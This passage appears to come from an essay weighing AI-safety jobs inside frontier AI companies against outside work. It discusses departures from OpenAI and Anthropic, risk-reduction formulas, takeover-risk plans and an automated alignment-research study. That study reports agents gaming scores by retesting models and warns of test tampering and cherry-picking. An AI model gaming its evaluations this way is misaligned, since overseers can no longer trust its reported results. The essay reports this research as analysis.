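| Beth Barnes | Researcher at OpenAI, left in summer 2022 | Wanted a neutral testing organisation and expected to be more effective outside | Founded METR | METR staff now work inside Anthropic |
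| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher at OpenAI, left in April 2024 | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI | Founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI | His refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement helped to expose its terms |
| Jan Leike | Joint leader of Superalignment at OpenAI, left in May 2024 | Had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and his team had struggled for compute | Joined Anthropic to lead alignment research | OpenAI disbanded the team |
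| Miles Brundage | Leader of AGI Readiness at OpenAI, left in October 2024 | Wanted more independence and more freedom to publish | Founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies | OpenAI moved his team's staff to other departments |
| Steven Adler | Safety researcher at OpenAI, left in November 2024 | Gave no single reason, but said the pace of AI development terrified him | Writes independently about AI safety | None that is clear |
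| Mrinank Sharma | Leader of safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 | Wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions | Planned to study poetry | None that is clear |

Barnes and Kokotajlo had the clearest effects. Barnes built an organisation that several developers now work with, which she could not have done as an OpenAI employee. Kokotajlo risked losing his shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and the publicity that followed made it easier for other former employees to speak.

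When Leike and Brundage left OpenAI, each left behind colleagues who lost their separate team as well as its leader. But Anthropic gained from Leike's move, so his departure was not a loss to the field. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have kept either team if its leader had stayed.

The table overstates how much people usually achieve by leaving because it includes only people whose departures attracted attention, some of whom were already well known. It omits, for example, an engineer who leaves quietly and takes a job at a bank.

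### Did they leave in protest?

Readers of Shlegeris's post about the ten employees argued over how to interpret such departures. One commenter thought that perhaps only one or two of those who left had quit to protest poor safety policies, and that none of them had considered staying a viable option.

Another participant counted about six people, including Kokotajlo, Adler and Brundage, who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they announced they were leaving. He conceded that it was hard to prove why they had left, but thought they had clearly used the occasion to protest. The first commenter objected that Brundage's stated reasons did not mention safety policies. The other participant agreed that they didn't, but pointed to Brundage's harsh writing about OpenAI since then.

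A former OpenAI employee then explained why the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. A significant reason for leaving had been that OpenAI's leaders seemed untrustworthy, which the former employee considered separate from having bad safety policies. It is hard to know which policies a company should have, and safety staff had often pushed for ones whose main value was to show that the company was serious. The former employee wanted OpenAI to improve its security, but someone leaving over that would first have found out what protections the company had and objected internally to the gaps.

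Despite the dispute over numbers, the first commenter is right that advice against quitting in protest does not apply to a researcher who leaves because she expects to do better work elsewhere or no longer trusts her employer. Barnes and Brundage both gave reasons of this kind. Kokotajlo's loss of confidence is an example of the second reason, though his refusal to sign was also a protest.

Whether staying was viable depended on the work a person hoped to do. One participant thought it would have been viable for someone willing to tolerate an unpleasant workplace and focus on implementing safety measures, or on preparing to implement them later. That describes a safeguards engineer better than it describes Leike, whose research needed compute that OpenAI kept refusing to provide.

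Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff. Someone thinking of leaving one could first consider whether a different job there would suit her. A researcher who cannot get compute for her experiments might still extend a monitor to cover tests that nobody is watching. If she would hate that work or do it badly, the advice gives her much less reason to stay.

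## When is one more insider worth more than one more outsider?

A researcher who wonders whether to follow Shlegeris's advice and stay at a careless company can roughly estimate what she would achieve in each place. If total risk is the chance that AI from any company causes a catastrophe, then:

- Inside value = the company's share of total risk × the cut a measure makes in that company's risk × the rise in the chance that the company adopts it − any harm she does by working there
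- Outside value = the same product for each company that might adopt her work, added together

Suppose an employee's company accounts for 25% of total risk, and a new monitor would cut the company's risk by 10%. If she stays, the chance that the company adopts the monitor rises from 30% to 50%, an increase of 20 percentage points. Staying therefore reduces expected total risk by 25% × 10% × 20%, or 0.5%.

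At a nonprofit she would have less influence over any one company, but all of them could use her work. If she raised the chance of adoption by 4 percentage points at every company, she would remove 10% × 4%, or 0.4%, of total risk. Staying does slightly more good, by 0.1% of total risk. If she could manage 5 points from outside, the two jobs would do equal good.

The monitor works equally well in both cases, so the choice depends on her influence and the company's share of the risk. If the company accounts for 25% of total risk, an insider has to be more than four times as effective there as an outsider is at each company. She has to be more than twice as effective if the share is half, and more than ten times as effective if it is a tenth. This favours working inside a careless company that is far ahead of its rivals.

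The value of an outsider's work also depends on which companies adopt it. Her work may have many users and still miss most of the risk if few of them are at careless companies. Suppose careful companies account for 20% of total risk and careless ones for 80%, and adopting her work cuts a company's risk by a tenth. If she raises the chance of adoption by 8 percentage points at the careful companies but only 1 point at the careless ones, she removes 0.24% of total risk.

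Nobody can measure these inputs, and a difference of 0.1% is much smaller than the likely error. If the insider's real effect is between 5 and 35 points, her inside value is between 0.13% and 0.88%. The formula is more useful for finding her break-even point. In this example, she should stay if she thinks she raises the chance of adoption by more than 16 points.

### Counting the alternative once

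The 0.4% that the researcher could achieve at the nonprofit is her opportunity cost. She should subtract it once, which leaves 0.1% in favour of staying. She could easily subtract it twice by mistake, first by valuing her job at only 0.1% because she is giving up the nonprofit, and then by comparing that 0.1% with the nonprofit's 0.4% and resigning.

She also has to subtract from the 20 points whatever the person hired in her place would add. If that person would raise the chance of adoption by 12 points, she adds only 8, and her inside value falls to 0.2%. The nonprofit might also have another good candidate. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight, but if she allows for it in one job and not the other, her comparison will be biased.

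People who already work at a company have better evidence about their influence than applicants do. One reader of *Ten people on the inside* suggested that some people who quit may have learned from experience that their efforts would not succeed. An insider who has proposed ten measures and seen the company adopt none has little reason to enter 20 points in the formula.

### When harm from speeding up AI reverses the answer

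In the example, staying is better by 0.1% of total risk, so the nonprofit becomes the better choice if staying also does more harm than that. If the researcher's work at the company speeds up AI enough to add 0.2% to total risk, her inside value falls from 0.5% to 0.3%. Work at a nonprofit can speed up AI too, and she should subtract that harm from the outside value.

The experts' estimates of how much one researcher speeds up AI roughly indicate the size of this harm. An average researcher might bring AGI forward by 15 hours, and an exceptional one by two months. If each lost month adds 1% to total risk, the average researcher adds about 0.02%, which barely affects the comparison. The exceptional one adds 2%, four times the benefit of the monitor. The most talented people therefore have the most reason to check whether their safety work also makes models more capable.

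The type of work matters as well. 80,000 Hours believes that training larger models on more data probably speeds up AI the most, and that fine-tuning finished models and building applications speed it up less. This distinction looks weaker now than it did in August 2024, when 80,000 Hours last made major changes to its review. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both part of post-training, and OpenAI now does reinforcement learning on such a large scale that METR is devoting the first phase of its work there to a single run.

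Some also argue that speeding up AI does less harm than it seems. If developers build powerful AI later, they may have much more computing power, so the final stages could go faster and leave less time to study models that are nearly dangerous. An unusually responsible company that moves faster might also keep careless ones from taking the lead. 80,000 Hours takes both arguments seriously but still thinks a reasonable rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress.

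Some people think such work is never acceptable while nobody has a plan to make AI safe. They would reject the formula itself because it allows a large enough benefit to outweigh the harm. 80,000 Hours sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work even if somebody else would do it anyway, but it would not rule out every job that might cause some harm.

### How many safety staff the company already has

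Shlegeris exempts Anthropic from his advice to stay because many people there would try to install reasonable safety techniques anyway. In the formula, one more insider raises the chance of adoption by less when the safety staff is already large. The figures below are invented, and are again for a company with 25% of total risk and a measure that cuts the company's risk by 10%.

| The researcher's position | Rise in the chance of adoption | Inside value |
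|---|---|---|
| She is the only safety-minded employee | 3 points | 0.08% |
| She works with a few capable colleagues | 20 points | 0.50% |
| The company already has many safety staff | 5 points | 0.13% |
| The company has many safety staff, but other companies also adopt her research | 5 points there and 4 points elsewhere | 0.43% |

The first row is low because one person may be unable to build a monitor, deal with its alarms and argue with managers all at once. Shah doubted that even ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much. If he is right, each of the first few good hires may make the next one more useful, and hires may start to add less only after that. Nobody has measured how many hires it takes to reach that point, but someone who wants to join a careless company might do better to join with a few others.

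At 0.13%, the researcher in the third row would do far more good at the nonprofit, but the fourth row shows why she might stay. Shlegeris wrote that it could still make sense to work at Anthropic, especially for someone who thinks it is a good place to do exportable research. At a well-staffed company, the research she is allowed to publish may therefore matter more than the measures she can install.

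The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that he moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic mainly so he could publish. DeepMind had made it considerably harder to get papers approved, and he had managed to publish only by pushing ahead regardless of the rules. He spent more than 20 hours talking to people at Anthropic, from its founders to junior researchers, and concluded that they wanted to publish safety research because every developer needs it. He admitted that he had received special treatment and did not know whether another recruit would get the same assurances.

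### Role, skill and temperament

The value of working inside can differ greatly between two people at the same company. A safeguards engineer whose team runs its own monitors might raise the chance of adoption by 20 percentage points. A product engineer who argues informally for the monitor might raise it by 1 point, which would reduce total risk by 0.025%. Her ordinary work could easily do more harm than that.

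80,000 Hours recommends avoiding jobs in capabilities research, product, fundraising, communications and most other departments, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping the company succeed. Exceptions include an operations job that helps a safety team work with the rest of the company. It also advises applicants to judge a company more by costly actions, such as large investments, than by its statements or the opinions of its staff, who mostly believe in the company.

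A person's skills affect how useful they would be both inside a company and outside it. Carlini had also considered founding a security nonprofit and, briefly, applying for a university post. He decided against both partly because he thought he was better at technical work than at advising people, and felt he lacked the skills either would require. An experienced manager who writes well for officials might reach the opposite conclusion about the same options.

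According to 80,000 Hours, people are more likely to do good at an AI company if they understand the risks very well, keep questioning the effects of their work and can follow strict security rules. They should also be financially and psychologically ready to leave, and less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. Those who have to persuade others need good social skills too.

People struggle to judge such traits in themselves, since few think they are easily influenced. Past behaviour is probably a better guide. Someone who has turned down a well-paid job on principle, or told a popular manager he was wrong, has some evidence that she could do so again. Someone who has always found a reason to wait should give less weight to her good intentions.

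### How much time is left

Outside work can take years to affect a company. Suppose half the risk falls within the next two years, and a new nonprofit needs two years before any company uses its research. Its work then comes too late to reduce that half of the risk, so its value in the example falls from 0.4% to 0.2%. An established nonprofit can start sooner, and a new employee also needs time to become useful, so the comparison depends on the jobs on offer.

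A company job is also easier to leave. Carlini noted that if Anthropic turned out to be terrible, he could leave after two months and nobody else would be worse off. If he had founded a nonprofit or joined a university, he would have wanted to stay for at least two or three years to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time.

If there is plenty of time, a junior employee may benefit more from learning at the company than from trying to change it. 80,000 Hours thinks frontier developers are among the best places to learn about AI, meet influential people and gain an impressive credential. But governments and independent evaluators may worry about hiring someone who has worked at one, especially if she still owns its shares. Someone who plans to become an evaluator could reduce that problem by selling her shares when she leaves.

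People can also reasonably plan for an AGI date they consider less likely. One reader of *Ten people on the inside* pointed out that alignment plans vary so much in usefulness that the best choice may help only in a minority of possible futures. Suppose a research project would remove 2% of total risk if AGI takes at least another ten years, and nothing if it arrives sooner. If the chance of a ten-year wait is 30%, the project removes 0.6% of total risk on average, slightly more than the insider's monitor.

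### What a change in political will would be worth

The monitor doesn't change the company's general attitude to safety. A person could instead try to change how much companies and governments are willing to do, which is the main way Greenblatt's plans differ. His Plan E ranks below Plan D, which has a small internal team. In Plan E hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to create more political will.

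An AI-generated abstract of Greenblatt's post gives a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A, which has strong international cooperation, and a 75% risk under Plan E. Transformer also reported the 7% figure, but the 75% figure is less certain because it comes only from the abstract.

If both figures are right, moving from Plan E to Plan A would cut the risk by 68 percentage points. Someone who raises the chance of that move by one percentage point therefore lowers the risk by 0.68 points, or about 0.9% of the original 75%. To match the insider's 0.5%, an outside campaigner would have to raise the chance by about 0.55 points. That is a lot of influence for one person to have over an agreement between governments, although a senior official or an unusually good organiser might have it.

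This probably overstates the effect of political will, because a world that could agree on Plan A would differ from a Plan E world in other ways. It might have more time or less hostility between countries.

According to the abstract, the estimates favour work on Plans C and D, in which company staff and leaders have a critical role. Plan A offers much more safety, but a few employees are much more likely to improve what their company does than to bring about a ten-year international slowdown. Plans D and E differ largely in whether a company has even a small team working on the problem. The first few insiders could therefore move a company from Plan E to Plan D by taking the jobs and getting some compute.

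### Does automated research make implementers more valuable?

Shah's team already had more ideas than it could put into Gemini, and AI may soon supply many more. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of an alignment researcher's job. The paper covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests already measure, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks.

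For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model and tested them in runs of about half an hour. They shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. A monitor read their code and rejected any method that used test questions or copied a stronger model's behaviour. The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

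Chen and his co-authors also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving each researcher up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents would cost about $128 for that time, not counting the chips they trained on. A researcher cost $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

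The comparison's conditions favoured the agents. They could test and improve their methods, and they produced roughly 150 scored attempts per problem, whereas the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Anthropic, which ran the programme behind the study, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the human figure averages six researchers, and Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

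Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, agents outperformed people on the open problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. If these results hold up, a company gains little by hiring another person mainly to suggest methods for problems it can already measure.

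But a method that does well in such a study may still be far from ready for a product. Chen and colleagues tested three general abilities and rejected a method only if it clearly damaged one of them. On all ten problems, the chosen method lowered the model's score for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Those drops were within the margin of error, so the methods passed. Someone at a company would have to find out whether the drops were real, then check the rest of Shah's 100 or so requirements.

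Anthropic has also tried this on a model much closer to a product. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The result is impressive, though nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. An outsider could not have run the experiment without access to the early version.

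Agents also need a test to work towards, and there may not be one for the most dangerous behaviour. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a badly configured hacking exercise that no model can solve within the rules. Agents could now train against those tests, but people first had to learn from the incidents what to measure.

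Someone also has to check the agents for cheating. Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that retested the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warned that a model that pursued high scores more aggressively could tamper with the tests or cherry-pick its results.

Automated research therefore seems to make implementers more valuable. Much of their programming may be automated too, so the scarce part of their job could become getting access, choosing among the methods and persuading other teams to accept the change, which are mostly tasks for insiders.

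The study also makes some outside work more valuable. An evaluator who discovers a new kind of misbehaviour and builds a good test for it gives every company's agents a problem to work on. Anthropic has released the software that runs its agents, and most of the experiments used small models that outsiders can obtain. A university group could use the software to develop methods on small models, but would still need an insider to try them on a frontier model.

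### Deciding in advance when to leave

An insider's estimates will change, and her willingness to act on them may change too. Carlini joined Anthropic for one year and planned to reconsider his priorities afterward. He did not expect full AGI within two or three years, but said that if it looked possible after that year, he should probably rethink his whole way of deciding.

A fixed term forces a decision, but a lot can go wrong in a year. An insider could also write down, before she starts, what would make her reconsider sooner:

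- She has spent less than half her time on safety work for three months.
- After a year, the company has adopted none of her measures, and no manager with the necessary authority has agreed to a date for one.
- The company stops her from publishing a safety method that other developers need, without a good security reason.
- The company releases a model that failed one of its own safety tests, or switches off the monitors on a dangerous experiment to save time.
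- She gets an outside offer that would beat her current job, which in the example means raising the chance of adoption by more than 5 points at every company.

The first condition guards against her job gradually changing. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to applicants for jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk. The third resembles Carlsmith's condition about being free to write publicly. Choosing the numbers before she has colleagues to disappoint matters more than their exact values.

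If one of these things happens, she should review her position within a couple of weeks, but she doesn't have to resign automatically. OpenAI made its largest safety changes just after its worst failures, and an insider who left on the day of the Hugging Face attack would have missed the chance to shape them. But she can always tell herself that the next few months will be critical. She could allow herself one extension, with a written reason and an end date, and leave if nothing has improved by then.

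She also has to be able to afford to leave. 80,000 Hours warns that pay at these companies often rewards staying, at least in the first few years, and that some people find it hard to leave when they think they should. If she receives $400,000 in shares every March and reviews whether to stay in February, she will probably decide to wait. She would do better to hold the review in April, with enough savings to live on for six months.

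Finally, she could give the list to a friend and ask him to raise it on the agreed date. He should understand AI risk well enough to question her reasons for staying, and his income should not depend on the company.
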